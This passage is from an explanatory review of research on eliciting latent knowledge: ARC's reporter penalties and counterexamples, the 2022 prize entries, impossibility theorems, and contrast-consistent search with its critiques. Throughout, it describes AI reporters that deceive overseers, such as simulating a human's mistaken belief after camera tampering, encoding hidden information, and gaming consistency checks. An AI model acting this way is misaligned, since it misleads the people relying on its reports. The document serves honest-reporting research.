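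The breaker reverses the order of events. A very competent robber first hacks the camera so that it will always show the diamond in place, and will attempt the theft only if nobody can detect it. Once the hack is complete, the predictor may not yet have computed whether the diamond will be stolen, but it is already clear that the owner will believe the diamond is safe. A reporter could answer "yes" as soon as it can establish *either* that the diamond is safe *or* that the owner will think so. Such a reporter can often stop earlier than an honest one and so incur a smaller penalty. In the hacked scenario it answers "yes" even if the diamond will be stolen, which is the mistake the owner most needs to avoid.

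This reporter isn't a pure human simulator, because it translates directly whenever that is the quickest way to an answer. Christiano and colleagues saw some promise in this. If a penalty forces the reporter to learn direct translation as one of several methods, it might be possible to extract that method and discard the shortcuts. They thought it plausible, though less than 50% likely, that they could improve the penalties enough for this to work.

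The idea also matters for probing experiments, where researchers have to choose which layer to probe. It justifies preferring an early layer only if the network computes the facts before it computes what somebody would say about them. The hacked camera example shows that this order isn't guaranteed, but it may still be the usual one.

### Penalising reporters that fit many predictors

A direct translator is specific to one predictor. It might check for a diamond in the room by testing whether variable 38 equals variable 187, but that test would be meaningless in a predictor with a different internal layout. A human simulator uses only the actions and the video, so it works with any predictor that represents those in the same way. ARC therefore considers a penalty that increases with the number of predictors a reporter can work with.

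A human simulator can avoid this penalty by checking which predictor it is attached to. It stores a description of the right predictor, makes a few spot checks before each answer, and outputs nonsense if they fail. It then works with exactly one predictor, as the penalty requires. The drawback is that it has to store the description, but this could be short even for an enormous predictor. For example, a simulation of physics may track a vast number of atoms that all obey the same few laws.

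### Penalising inconsistency

The last of ARC's penalties compares a reporter's answers across many scenarios. A human simulator gives the most convincing answer to each scenario separately, so its answers may be inconsistent. For example, in two nearly identical scenarios it might report tampering only in the one where a person could see it.

The report also gives a statistical example. A robber will steal the diamond unless the vault stops him. Normally the vault has a 1% chance of stopping him and a 1% chance of happening to tamper with the camera so that the diamond appears safe. But in some scenarios the vault's computer repeatedly accesses one location in its memory. The predictor has learned that this can corrupt the camera's data, which raises the chance of tampering to 49%. People can see the memory accesses but attach no importance to them. In these scenarios the camera shows a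 diamond about half the time.

A direct translator reports tampering in 49% of these scenarios, a safe diamond in 1%, and both in about 0.5%, as expected if the two events are independent (0.49 × 0.01 ≈ 0.005). The human simulator reports what a person would conclude from the camera image. Whenever the camera shows a diamond, a person would consider tampering and a successful defence equally likely, so each gets a probability of about 25% across all these scenarios. Independent events with those probabilities would coincide about 6% of the time, but the person would hardly ever conclude that both had happened, because either is enough to explain the image.

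| In scenarios with the memory accesses | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|
| Tampering | 49% | about 25% |
| Diamond safe | 1% | about 25% |
| Both, if the two were unrelated | about 0.5% | about 6% |
| Both, as reported | about 0.5% | well under 1% |

Nothing in the vault makes the two events less likely to occur together. The pattern arises only because the reporter infers what happened from the video, so penalizing such patterns would penalize the human simulator.

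Comparing a reporter's answers across scenarios might also make cheating harder. When a detective questions two suspects separately, neither knows what the other has been asked, so the easiest way for them to give matching stories is to tell the truth. Similarly, a dishonest reporter that doesn't know which other scenarios its answers will be compared with has to keep them consistent across a huge number of possibilities.

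The breaker responds with a reporter that starts from the human simulator's answers and changes some of them to remove suspicious patterns, so that it passes the checks. To do so, it needs information about where people's expectations are wrong. A model much smaller than the predictor could provide this, without many runs of the whole predictor. If the person's picture of the world has $N$ variables and the predictor has a trillion times $N$, a model with $2N$ might reveal most of the person's mistakes with a tiny fraction of the computation that direct translation needs.

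Christiano and colleagues suspect that some way of cheating always exists, because otherwise consistency would be enough to determine the truth, whereas in practice people choose between consistent stories partly by how simple they are. They call their argument "very far from watertight" and think some consistency check might still give honesty a large computational advantage.

A more demanding check can achieve more. The check in the memory example is demanding because it requires statistics from many scenarios and a reviewer who knows which patterns to expect. Contrast-consistent search uses a far weaker check, that a statement and its negation should get opposite answers. A human simulator could easily pass it, since a person who believes that the diamond is safe also denies that it is missing.

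None of this solves the problem, but the report does suggest what to do if a powerful AI arrived at short notice. It suggests training many reporters with different data and penalties, and treating a plan as dangerous if *any* of them reports tampering. This seems sensible. A human simulator is dangerous because it falsely reassures people, so one alarm should count for more than any number of reassurances. The rule would stop working if training rewarded reporters for raising alarms or for disagreeing with one another.

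### The 2022 prize

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) invited the public to submit proposals in January and February 2022. According to its *ELK prize results*, ARC received 197 proposals and awarded 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and 24 honourable mentions of $1,000 each, for a total of $274,000. The winning proposals also had counterexamples. ARC was pleased by the number and quality of the entries, but most explored approaches it had already considered.

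One popular idea starts from two scenarios with identical videos. In one, the diamond is safe, and in the other, it has been stolen and the camera hacked. The human simulator has to give the same answer in both scenarios, but the direct translator doesn't. Entrants therefore suggested rewarding reporters whose answers vary with the predictor's internal state.

A reporter can earn this reward by using the predictor's state as a source of arbitrary numbers. Suppose a person who watched a blurry video would give a 70% chance that the diamond is in place. The reporter reads two of the later decimal places of any activation and answers "yes" if they fall between 00 and 69 and "no" otherwise. Its answers vary with the predictor's state, and each is compatible with what the person saw, but they contain no information about the diamond. The trick requires little beyond simulating the person, so it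 succeeds whenever the human simulator was already simpler than the direct translator. ARC gave the best proposals of this type an honourable mention. In experiments, too, a reporter that responds to a network's activations isn't necessarily responding to the network's knowledge.

The largest group of prizewinners tried to reward information that is useful instead of merely variable. They would give the reporter's answers to a second AI that has to perform some task, most often guessing the predictor's activations, and reward the reporter if the answers helped. Random answers would be little use, and true ones seem a compact way to describe the situation. But a reporter could pass on information in code, through its choice of words or its answers to questions that nobody can check, such as what is happening on the dark side of the Moon. Restricting the reporter to short answers on relevant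 subjects would prevent only the crudest codes, because in any scenario where tampering is possible, many relevant facts can't be determined from the video, including whether there was tampering. The reporter could still encode information in its answers about those facts.

Sam Marks won a prize for a proposal based on continuity. A robber repeatedly tries to put up a screen in front of the camera, taking one second the first time and half as long on each new attempt. On the tenth attempt, the screen goes up between two frames of the video. Very little has changed since the ninth attempt, and the direct translator's answers are almost the same. The human simulator, which has reported a theft nine times, now reports that the diamond is safe. Penalizing sudden changes in the answers would expose the human simulator, provided that similar situations produce similar activations. The proposal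 fails if the predictor represents the world in something like sentences, because inserting the word "not" barely changes a sentence but greatly changes what it describes.

Three other winning entries proposed starting with a predictor so simple that honest translation is the easiest way to answer questions, then gradually updating the reporter as the predictor grows. ARC notes that many machine-learning researchers are optimistic for the same reason, since a system that is honest early in training should need only small updates to stay honest. The counterexample is a predictor that develops an entirely new way of making predictions. The reporter then has to learn a new translation for that part, and simulating a person might be simpler. It could end up honest about knowledge the predictor stores in one form and dishonest about knowledge it stores in another.

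These counterexamples are weaker than they may appear because they require increasingly specific assumptions about the predictor. The Alignment Research Center awarded prizes partly because defeating the proposals took further pessimistic assumptions. Under the rules of the game, one conceivable predictor is enough to defeat a strategy, but someone who wants to use the strategy on an actual network would need to know whether that network is built the way the counterexample assumes.

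### The 2026 impossibility theorems

ARC's arguments are informal, and nobody had proved in general that training can produce a human simulator until Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) did so in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*. Their proof uses causal influence diagrams, which resemble the Bayes nets of the SmartVault example but distinguish between facts about the world, decisions and rewards. An arrow from a variable to a decision means that the agent knows the variable's value when it decides, and an arrow from a variable to a reward means that the reward depends on that variable.

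One of their examples is an AI that judges whether code is correct. Let $Y$ be whether the code is actually correct, $D$ the AI's answer, $E$ a human engineer's verdict, and $U$ the reward, which is 1 if the AI's answer matches the engineer's verdict and 0 otherwise. The developers can base the reward only on what they observe, so when a bug is too subtle for the engineer to find, $Y$ has no direct influence on the reward.

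The proof relies on a distinction between truthfulness and honesty. An answer is truthful if $D=Y$. It is honest if it is the most probable one according to the AI's own model of the world, given what it has observed:

$$D=\arg\max_y\Pr\nolimits_A(Y=y\mid\text{observations})$$

Friedl and colleagues illustrate the difference between honesty and truthfulness with a football referee. A referee who trusts a linesman's mistaken report and gives the player offside is honest without being truthful. So is one who wrongly thinks the linesmen have taken bribes and overrules a correct report. The first lacks information and the second has a bad model of the world. If an AI has neither problem, its best guesses are always right, so its honest answers are the same as the truthful ones. Friedl and colleagues prove this for AIs above some threshold of capability. Rewarding true answers would therefore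 reward honesty if the evaluator always knew the truth.

Real evaluators don't, and this allows for what Friedl and colleagues call an evaluation simulator. It gives the answer the evaluator believes, whether the evaluator is a person or an automated test. The human simulator is the case where the evaluator is a person.

Theorem 5.1 concerns evaluators who make predictable mistakes during training. Suppose the engineer tends to overlook one type of bug. The AI is 95% sure that a program contains such a bug, and 90% sure that the engineer will label the program correct. Its expected reward is 0.9 for answering "correct" and 0.1 for answering "incorrect". To maximise its reward, it has to give the answer it believes to be false. The theorem generalises this. If the best guess about the evaluator's verdict ever differs from the best guess about the truth during training, every AI that earns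 the maximum reward is an evaluation simulator. ARC had reached the same conclusion about systematic labelling errors.

Theorem 5.2, the impossibility result, assumes that the evaluator makes no mistakes in training but would make some elsewhere. The proof compares two goals, giving the most probable answer and giving the evaluator's answer. The same behaviour is best for both goals throughout training. An AI that always pursues the second goal perfectly therefore earns the maximum reward in training, so a training strategy that is indifferent between agents with maximum reward may produce it. When this AI is asked about a program with a bug that the engineer would miss, it answers "correct" although its own model of the world implies otherwise.

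The proof is short because it relies mostly on the assumption of indifference. Friedl and colleagues call a strategy indifferent between two agents if, as far as the developers know, it might produce either one. The theorem is therefore partly about what the developers don't know, and it gives no estimate of how often training would produce an evaluation simulator. If honest reporters were simpler or faster than evaluation simulators, a strategy that reliably selected for simplicity or speed would not be indifferent between them, and the theorem wouldn't apply to it. ARC's penalties are attempts to find such a strategy.

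The theorem also assumes that feedback depends only on the AI's behaviour. It does not cover feedback based on a network's activations, which Friedl and colleagues suggest that experimenters try. It further assumes that the AI and its developers describe the world with the same variables, which excludes ontology mismatch. This last assumption makes the result more worrying, because the problem would remain even if people and AI shared all their concepts.

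Theorem 5.1 also needs careful reading because it applies only to AIs that earn the maximum possible reward. A strategy that favors honesty strongly enough might accept a slightly lower reward rather than copy a few mistakes. Christiano and colleagues expected such a margin of error. The theorem doesn't address how many mistakes a reporter can tolerate in practice.

### What theory left to measurement

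Christiano, at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), had given a worst-case solution roughly even odds. In October 2024, *A bird's eye view of ARC's research* described most of the approaches in ARC's 2021 report as "alternatives that we are no longer pursuing". ARC had turned to mechanistic anomaly detection, which tries to explain mathematically why a network behaves as it does, in the hope of detecting when an output looks good for an unusual reason. The closest idea in the 2021 report was to ask *why* a reporter's answers are consistent, which Christiano and colleagues had said was probably the approach that excited them most.

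That plan has become less central too. The Alignment Research Center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, a later, undated post giving one researcher's personal view, lists mechanistic anomaly detection as an optional part of the agenda and says it is "mostly on the back burner". Nobody has yet stated it as a well-defined mathematical conjecture. ARC now works mainly on estimating from a network's weights how often the network would do something catastrophic, without waiting for an example.

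So theoretical work has neither produced a method that rules out the human simulator nor shown that one is impossible. Much depends on whether the truth is simpler to read from real networks than the answer a person would give. Christiano and colleagues discuss the easiest case, in which a single neuron tracks whether the diamond is in the room. A search limited to simple reporters could find that neuron, but it might instead find one that tracks whether a *person* thinks the diamond is there. They suggest telling the two apart by their relationships to other neurons. In the hardest case, the translation is more complicated than the predictor itself, and a reporter flexible enough to express it could also invent whatever answers its evaluators were looking for.

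An experimenter can find out where a given network lies between these extremes by training a linear probe only on questions where the truth and the person's answer agree, then testing it on questions where they differ. This requires an independent way to check the truth. If the probe gives the true answer on the test questions, simplicity favoured the direct translator in that network. If it gives the person's answer, training has produced the human simulator that ARC described.

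## 2022: contrast-consistent search looks for truth without labels

ARC argues that a reporter can learn to simulate people because people supply the labels it learns from. *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye and colleagues, 2022) proposed one response that uses no labels, contrast-consistent search (CCS). CCS looks for a direction in a model's activations that behaves as truth should, so that if a statement scores high along it, the statement's negation scores low.

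Burns and colleagues expect that making models larger won't stop them from repeating human errors, because the problem comes from what training rewards. *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems* (2025) describes an advantage of unsupervised probes: they don't assume that what the model treats as true matches what people labelled as true.

Burns (2022), the paper's first author, gives a further reason in a companion post for AI safety researchers, *How "Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision" Fits Into a Broader Alignment Scheme*. Burns argues that the main difference between GPT-3 and a far more capable successor is that people can check GPT-3's answers. Methods that depend on human feedback may fail once people can't check the answers. A method that never uses human judgement has no obvious reason to fail then, so its success on questions people can answer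 is some evidence that it will work on questions they can't. Burns also avoids using the model's own replies, because they are predictions of what people would write.

ARC wanted a method that would work for any conceivable predictor, while Burns was willing to rely on regularities found in real networks. Removing the labels removes the incentive to copy labelling mistakes, but the model still learned from human text and may well have a feature for what people believe. Whether CCS avoids the human simulator therefore depends on which features pass its test.

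### Contrast pairs and normalisation

CCS starts with questions that have two possible answers, such as whether cats are mammals. It writes each question twice, once followed by "Yes" and once by "No", so one text is true and the other false. For a film review, the two answers might be "positive" and "negative". CCS then runs the model on both texts and takes the activations at the last token of each, $\phi(x^+)$ for "Yes" and $\phi(x^-)$ for "No".

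The two texts differ in their last word as well as in their truth, and a probe could easily pick up the word. CCS therefore normalises the "Yes" texts and the "No" texts separately, subtracting each group's mean and dividing by its standard deviation:

$$\tilde\phi(x^+)=\frac{\phi(x^+)-\mu^+}{\sigma^+},\qquad \tilde\phi(x^-)=\frac{\phi(x^-)-\mu^-}{\sigma^-}$$

Burns and colleagues say that the division matters less, but that CCS doesn't work without the subtraction. To see why, suppose one activation is 3 for texts ending in "Yes" and −3 for texts ending in "No", with 1 added if the text is true and subtracted if it is false.

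| Question | Answer | Text is | Raw activation | After subtracting the group's mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Are cats mammals? | Yes | true | 4 | 1 |
| Are cats mammals? | No | false | −4 | −1 |
| Is 7 × 8 equal to 54? | Yes | false | 2 | −1 |
| Is 7 × 8 equal to 54? | No | true | −2 | 1 |

The "Yes" texts have a mean of 3 and the "No" texts a mean of −3. Before the subtraction, the activation's sign shows which word the text ends with. Afterwards, it shows whether the text is true.

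This works because "Yes" is the right answer to half of the questions. If it were right for all of them, the means would be 4 and −4, and subtracting them would remove the information about truth along with the information about the word. Burns and colleagues used the labels to balance their datasets so that both answers were right equally often, which nobody could do with questions that people can't answer.

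### The loss

CCS then fits a linear probe with a sigmoid, $p(x)=\sigma(\theta^\top\tilde\phi(x)+b)$, which gives each text a number between 0 and 1. A supervised probe would compare this number with a label. CCS compares the two numbers for each pair with each other, using a loss with two parts:

$$L_{\text{consistency}}=\big[p(x^+)-(1-p(x^-))\big]^2,\qquad L_{\text{confidence}}=\min\{p(x^+),\,p(x^-)\}^2$$

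The consistency loss is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. A probe could achieve this by always answering 0.5, so the confidence loss penalises the pair unless at least one probability is close to 0. Suppose the probe gives the "Yes" text 0.9 and the "No" text 0.2. The consistency loss is (0.9 − 0.8)² = 0.01 and the confidence loss is 0.2² = 0.04, for a total of 0.05. The table compares this with other pairs.

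| $p(x^+)$ | $p(x^-)$ | Consistency loss | Confidence loss | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The third row shows why the confidence loss isn't enough by itself, since a probe that called every text false would satisfy it perfectly.

Burns and colleagues minimise the average loss over all pairs. They start from ten random sets of weights and keep the result with the lowest loss, which again requires no labels. (*LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems* later restated the objective so that a standard matrix calculation solves it directly.) To answer a question, the probe averages its two estimates of the probability that the answer is "Yes":

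$$\tilde p(q)=\tfrac12\big[p(x^+)+(1-p(x^-))\big]$$

For the pair with 0.9 and 0.2, this gives (0.9 + 0.8)/2 = 0.85, so the answer is "Yes".

However, the last two rows of the table have the same loss, so CCS can sort the texts into two groups but can't tell which group is true. Burns and colleagues try both labelings on each test set and report the higher accuracy. A probe that got 40% of the answers right would therefore be reported as 60% accurate, and flipping a coin for each of 400 test questions would score about 52% on average.

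Burns and colleagues also suggest that it is possible in principle to tell which group is true without labels. If two statements land in different groups, one is true and the other false, so joining them with "and" makes a false statement and joining them with "or" makes a true one. Where the joined statements land would show which group is which, provided the model understands "and" and "or".

A human simulator would also have a loss of zero if the person it imitates had a firm opinion on every question. The test with "and" and "or" wouldn't detect it either, because that person would reject "the diamond is safe and the diamond is missing".

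### Results on ten datasets

Burns and colleagues tested CCS with six language models on ten datasets. The questions covered the sentiment of film and product reviews, the topics of news and encyclopedia articles, whether one sentence follows from another, which ending suits a story, everyday facts, and physical common sense. They took 1,000 examples from each dataset (500 from the smallest), fitted the probe on 60% of them and tested it on the rest. They worded each question in about nine ways and averaged the results.

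"Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision" compared CCS with two ways of using the model's own output. Zero-shot prompting picks the answer to which the model gives the higher probability. Some models favour one answer whatever the question, so calibrated zero-shot prompting shifts the threshold until the model picks each answer half of the time. Logistic regression on the same activations, trained with the correct labels, served as an upper bound on the accuracy to expect from CCS. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

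| Model | Zero-shot | Calibrated zero-shot | CCS | Logistic regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | 60.1 | 64.3 | 62.1 | 79.8 |
| DeBERTa | 68.6 | 76.3 | 78.5 | 86.1 |
| GPT-J | 53.2 | 56.0 | 61.7 | 78.0 |
| T5 | 55.4 | 58.8 | 71.5 | 84.6 |
| UnifiedQA | 76.8 | 80.4 | 82.1 | 89.8 |
| Mean of these five | 62.8 | 67.2 | 71.2 | 83.7 |
| T0 | 87.9 | 90.5 | 77.6 | 90.7 |

Averaged over five models, CCS reached 71.2% accuracy without using any labels, compared with 67.2% for calibrated zero-shot prompting. Its accuracy also varied about half as much with the wording of the question. The average leaves out T0 because its developers had trained it on nine of the ten datasets. T5 accounts for almost two thirds of the gain, and the other four models gained less than 2 points on average.

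Burns and colleagues also tried a simpler method, running PCA on the differences within the normalised pairs. It scored 70.1%, only about a point below CCS, which suggests that the two-part loss adds little. They conclude that truth is a prominent feature of the differences and easy to find. CCS sometimes did well with a single contrast pair, although the results varied greatly between datasets.

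"Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision" fitted each probe on one dataset and tested it on the others, to check that CCS hadn't merely learned a peculiarity of one dataset, such as which answer word is usually right. A probe fitted on Amazon product reviews reached 71.8% accuracy on average, slightly more than probes fitted and tested on the same dataset. So the direction it found has some meaning across datasets. It could represent truth, but it could also represent a person's opinions, which would carry over from product reviews to news topics just as well.

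The accuracy figures don't distinguish a direct translator from a human simulator, because people can answer the questions in all ten datasets. For example, anyone who reads a product review can usually tell whether the customer was satisfied. The translator and the simulator would therefore give the same answers to nearly all of the questions.

*Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) tested CCS on harder material. Its accuracy was 67% on solutions to school mathematics problems (GSM8K), 63% on TruthfulQA and 53% on Alpaca, a set of comparisons between chatbot replies. A newer method without human labels scored 77%, 91% and 68% on the same three datasets. It searches for a set of labels that are logically consistent and that the model can predict from one another. But it relies on the model's output, which Burns had deliberately avoided, so its higher accuracy doesn't make it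 safer from the human simulator.

A test on TruthfulQA could separate the two reporters only if the sign of the probe were chosen without using accuracy on that dataset. The questions invite common misconceptions, so a probe that reported popular beliefs ought to do badly. But the experimenters again chose the sign that gave the higher accuracy on each dataset. On a dataset made up entirely of disagreement cases, a perfect human simulator would get every answer wrong, and this rule would turn its score from 0% into 100%.

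### Misleading prompts

Burns and colleagues also tested whether CCS would keep working when a model gives false answers. They began each prompt with a series of questions and absurd answers, such as that telescopes work using beams from the eye. A language model tends to continue in the style of the text it has read, so they hoped it would answer the real question wrongly too.

This worked on only one of the six models, UnifiedQA. Its accuracy with calibrated zero-shot prompting fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while its accuracy with CCS rose from 82.1% to 83.8%. The other models' accuracy changed by at most about 3 points, and GPT-J's improved. The UnifiedQA result is encouraging, but the experiment is uninformative about the other five models.

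It is also unclear why UnifiedQA's answers got worse. Burns and colleagues found that a prefix with *correct* answers had a similar effect, so the unusual prompt may have confused the model instead of making it imitate falsehoods. After a film review, the misleading prefix made UnifiedQA assign high probability to mostly irrelevant words, including many numbers, instead of "positive", "negative" and their synonyms. The researchers take this as some evidence of imitation, since several of the absurd answers in the prefix were numbers. But responding to a film review with a number seems more like confusion than imitation.

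The choice of layer made a large difference. The probe whose accuracy held up under the prefix used activations from UnifiedQA's encoder, which processes the input text. When CCS used activations from the decoder, which produces the reply, the prefix lowered its accuracy from 81.0% to 73.5%, almost as large a drop as in the model's own answers. This fits ARC's suggestion that a reporter should read from early in the computation, before the network has computed its reply.

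In another test, Burns and colleagues used a version of DeBERTa that had learned only to fill in missing words. They placed the answer in the middle of the prompt so that the output at the end would contain little information. CCS classified Amazon reviews with 93.7% accuracy, compared with 71.6% for a method that used the output. So CCS can find information that a model's output doesn't contain, or contains only in a weaker form.

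Both tests separate what is true from what the model outputs, but not from what people believe, because an absurd claim about telescopes doesn't change anyone's opinion of whether a film review is positive. Burns and colleagues did not test models that lie on purpose because they knew of no suitable way to do so, and they recommend it as a stress test for future work. They add that CCS can work only if the model can judge whether a statement is true and does so while reading it, and that nobody knows exactly when models meet these conditions.

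### Burns's four hypotheses

The paper doesn't discuss the human simulator, but the companion post does. In it, Burns says the results don't show that anyone can distinguish what a model believes from what a human would say. He guesses that the models of 2022 had features corresponding very roughly to what a human would call true, "and that's it". If so, CCS found the human simulator's answer because the models had no separate feature for what they themselves believed. He expected a superhuman language model, which he calls GPT-n, to have both features, and CCS might find either one.

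Burns argued that a model trained to predict human text might still represent truths that no human knows. If a prompt lists questions that only GPT-n can answer, each followed by the correct answer, a good enough predictor should continue the list with more correct answers. To do this, it must represent that the answers so far were correct, much as a model represents that a review is enthusiastic and predicts more enthusiasm. Burns estimated a 75 to 80% chance that a superhuman model would represent truth in this way or could easily be modified to do so, with most of that probability on the second possibility.

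His plan for picking out the model's own beliefs rests on four hypotheses:

1. GPT-n consistently represents only a few truth-like features. It might often be useful to work out whether a statement is true and whether a human would think so, but rarely whether Bill Gates would.
2. Researchers can find all of these features, for example by running CCS once and then searching for another direction with a low loss that isn't correlated with the first.
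3. One of the features is what GPT-n takes to be true. With eight candidates, three yes-or-no facts about the right one would be enough to identify it, and with 1,024 candidates, ten would do.
4. Researchers can supply these few facts without human labels.

For the fourth hypothesis, Burns describes a test that he credits to Beth Barnes. It uses questions that GPT-n can answer and people can't. On these questions, the feature for what a human would say should be close to 50%, because people don't know the answer, while the feature for GPT-n's beliefs should be close to 0 or 100%. Researchers could then tell the two features apart without knowing any of the answers.

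A commenter objected that people are often confident and wrong, particularly when they think they have all the relevant evidence. The owner of the SmartVault is in this position when watching the faked video. Burns replied that researchers can choose questions on which people have no real opinion. This seems to partly answer the objection, because once researchers have identified the right feature on those questions, they can use it to ask about the diamond. But a language model learns from what people write, and people write confidently about many things they know nothing about, so the feature for human opinion may not stay near 50% even on well-chosen questions.

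GPT-n might also have a feature for what a hostile AI would say, and that feature would give equally confident answers. Burns suggests that a simulated liar has to keep track of when it is lying. If so, the cases where the two features disagree should be easier to predict from the liar's activations than from the honest ones. He offers this only as a sketch.

The first hypothesis drew the most damaging objection. Another commenter imagined a model that stores each fact in its own activation, which is 1 for a text that asserts the fact and −1 for a text that denies it. A probe can give each activation a large positive or negative weight, and every combination of weights passes the consistency check because reversing a statement always reverses its score. With 20 facts there are 2²⁰ combinations, or more than a million, and each amounts to a different set of beliefs. The commenter thought that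 real models were unlikely to store facts this way but might well store *groups* of facts, such as claims that Democrats accept and Republicans reject, and that 20 groups would cause the same problem.

Listing every truth-like feature would then be hopeless, although some might be much easier to find than others. Critics of CCS mainly asked which ones it finds in practice. Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) report in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* that CCS and most similar methods tend to follow the most prominent feature of a dataset, such as the political leaning of a statement, even when the prompt asks whether the statement is correct.

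### Christiano's reply

Christiano replied to Burns in a comment on the post. He liked the paper and agreed with much of the post, but he doubted that the absence of labels was what mattered. He thought unsupervised methods work well if the model represents truth in a sufficiently simple way, and that supervised methods with a penalty on complexity need much the same assumption. If truth corresponds to a single direction, answering honestly is much simpler than almost any of the ways of cheating in ARC's report, and either kind of method should find it. He therefore saw "how simply truth is represented" as the core question. He thought it more likely than not that reporting the truth is simpler than saying whatever minimises the loss, at least for some time after models surpass people, and he called testing this a key priority.

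He was relaxed about other truth-like features because a linear probe is too simple to work out what would look true to a person. But Burns was worried about a feature that the language model has already computed, which a probe may be able to read as easily as the truth. Christiano said that stricter consistency checks should easily rule out the alternatives. ARC's report had been less optimistic about such checks.

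Christiano also thought that matching zero-shot accuracy was weak evidence. A model that is about to answer "Yes" must have activations that lead to "Yes", so it is no surprise that a direction in the activations predicts answers about as well as the output does. CCS would have to do clearly better than the output to show it had found something else. Burns agreed that such directions should exist, but he would have expected finding one to require labels.

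As for how much better CCS did, Christiano estimated that it covered "about half of the gap" between zero-shot prompting and logistic regression. The published averages give a smaller share:

$$\frac{71.2-62.8}{83.7-62.8}\approx 40\%\ \text{(uncalibrated)},\qquad \frac{71.2-67.2}{83.7-67.2}\approx 24\%\ \text{(calibrated)}$$

The calibrated figure is fairer, because CCS benefits from balanced answers just as calibration does. By that measure, only T5 came close to half, at 49%, and CCS did worse than RoBERTa's own answers.

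Even the correct share is hard to interpret, because logistic regression is an imperfect measure of what the model knows. Labelled examples also teach a probe what the task is, such as where a dataset's creators drew the line between two news topics. CCS doesn't close most of the gap, but some of what remains may have nothing to do with knowledge. Logistic regression is also linear, so it can't show how much the model knows in a form that no linear probe can read.

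Christiano was particularly interested in whether such methods would work on a system that plays Go and has never learned from true sentences written by people. This system would be similar to the StarCraft player he had suggested testing in 2021. Burns said he was already working on that kind of question.

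## 2023: what contrast-consistent search finds instead of knowledge

In 2023, other researchers examined why CCS can sort true texts from false ones. They found that many features besides knowledge also give a low CCS loss, and that CCS tends to find whichever feature stands out most in the data.

### Twenty probes instead of one

In March 2023, Fabien Roger reran the experiments with two of the original models, UnifiedQA and GPT-J, on datasets where supervised probes reached at least 90% accuracy. One result in CCS's favour was that a single probe fitted on all the datasets together did about as well as a separate probe for each, so CCS hadn't merely picked up a different feature in every dataset.

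But untrained probes with random weights also did surprisingly well, averaging about 75% accuracy on some of the easier datasets. This is partly because the scoring rule picks the better of a probe's two possible signs. The rest suggests that truth, or something that coincides with it on these questions, affects so many activations that even a random direction picks some of it up. CCS still did much better, and Burns replied that going from 75% to 95% accuracy removes four out of five errors.

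Roger also tested whether CCS finds a unique direction by fitting 20 probes in sequence, each restricted to directions at right angles to all the earlier ones. Average accuracy declined only slightly, particularly on UnifiedQA. This was a problem for Burns's plan to list a model's truth-like features and identify the right one with a few known facts. Mixtures of the 20 directions often worked too, so Roger estimated that choosing between them would take at least 20 yes-or-no facts.

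Burns replied that 20 directions don't necessarily represent 20 sets of beliefs. If true and false texts form two well-separated clusters in a space with thousands of dimensions, many different boundaries will separate them and give the same answers. The reply is fair because Roger hadn't shown that the probes disagreed about any particular kind of question. The datasets contained hardly any disagreement cases to test this.

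Roger also found that deleting one direction, the difference in means between true and false texts, reduced the accuracy of both CCS and supervised probes to about 50%. Burns took this as a sign that there was really only one truth-like feature, but the result can't distinguish one feature from several. The deletion gives true and false texts the same average activations, which usually leaves a linear classifier with little to use. When a commenter created synthetic data with two independent features that each predicted the label, the same deletion disabled both.

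Roger's more damaging finding was that CCS probes sometimes had a higher loss on held-out questions than a probe that answers 0.4 to everything, even though the CCS probes classified most of the questions correctly. The constant probe has a total loss of 0.2, with 0.04 from the consistency loss and 0.16 from the confidence loss. The CCS probes often called both texts in a pair true, or both false, and got the right answer only because they gave the true text a higher probability. So the accuracy of CCS on new questions didn't depend on its answers being consistent.

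CCS also depends on the labels that Burns and colleagues used to balance their datasets. *Ground-Truth Label Imbalance Impairs the Performance of Contrast-Consistent Search*, a post from August 2023, showed that unbalanced training data can make the method fail, and argued that CCS is therefore not truly unsupervised.

### The work done by contrast pairs

In May 2023, Scott Emmons pointed out that PCA on the differences within contrast pairs and another standard method had reached 97 to 98% of CCS's accuracy in the original paper. He concluded that most of CCS's accuracy came from the contrast pairs. Researchers had used a similar technique in 2016 to find a direction for gender from the differences within ten pairs of words such as "she" and "he".

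Emmons also explained why such different methods perform alike, with a derivation credited to Nora Belrose. Let $X$ and $Y$ be the scores of the two texts in a pair along some direction. Normalisation gives both an average of zero, so the variance of their difference is

$$\mathrm{Var}(X-Y)=\underbrace{E[X^2]+E[Y^2]}_{\text{confidence}}\;\underbrace{-\,2E[XY]}_{\text{consistency}}$$

PCA looks for the direction where this variance is largest. The confidence terms are large when scores are far from zero, and the consistency term adds to the total when the two scores have opposite signs. A pair with scores of 1 and −1 contributes 4, a pair with 1 and 1 contributes nothing, and a pair with 0.1 and −0.1 contributes 0.04. PCA therefore favors both confidence and consistency, the two properties that CCS's loss was designed to reward.

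*LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems* later tested the two parts of the loss separately on Llama-2-7B, using five datasets on which CCS does well. The full loss gave 87 to 100% accuracy, the confidence loss alone 81 to 100%, and the consistency loss alone only 60 to 70%. A probe can easily achieve consistency along a direction in which the activations hardly vary, because both probabilities then stay close to 0.5. The confidence loss pulls the probe towards directions with more variation. This helps if truth is what varies most within the pairs, but the loss pulls just as strongly towards any other feature that varies most.

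The same experiments show exceptions to Emmons's conclusion. When the probes read the activations at the full stop instead of the answer word, PCA on the differences scored 51% on statements about cities, while CCS scored 98%. The gap was similar on two other datasets. So the CCS loss sometimes makes a large difference to accuracy, though not because it singles out knowledge.

### Probes that detect "not"

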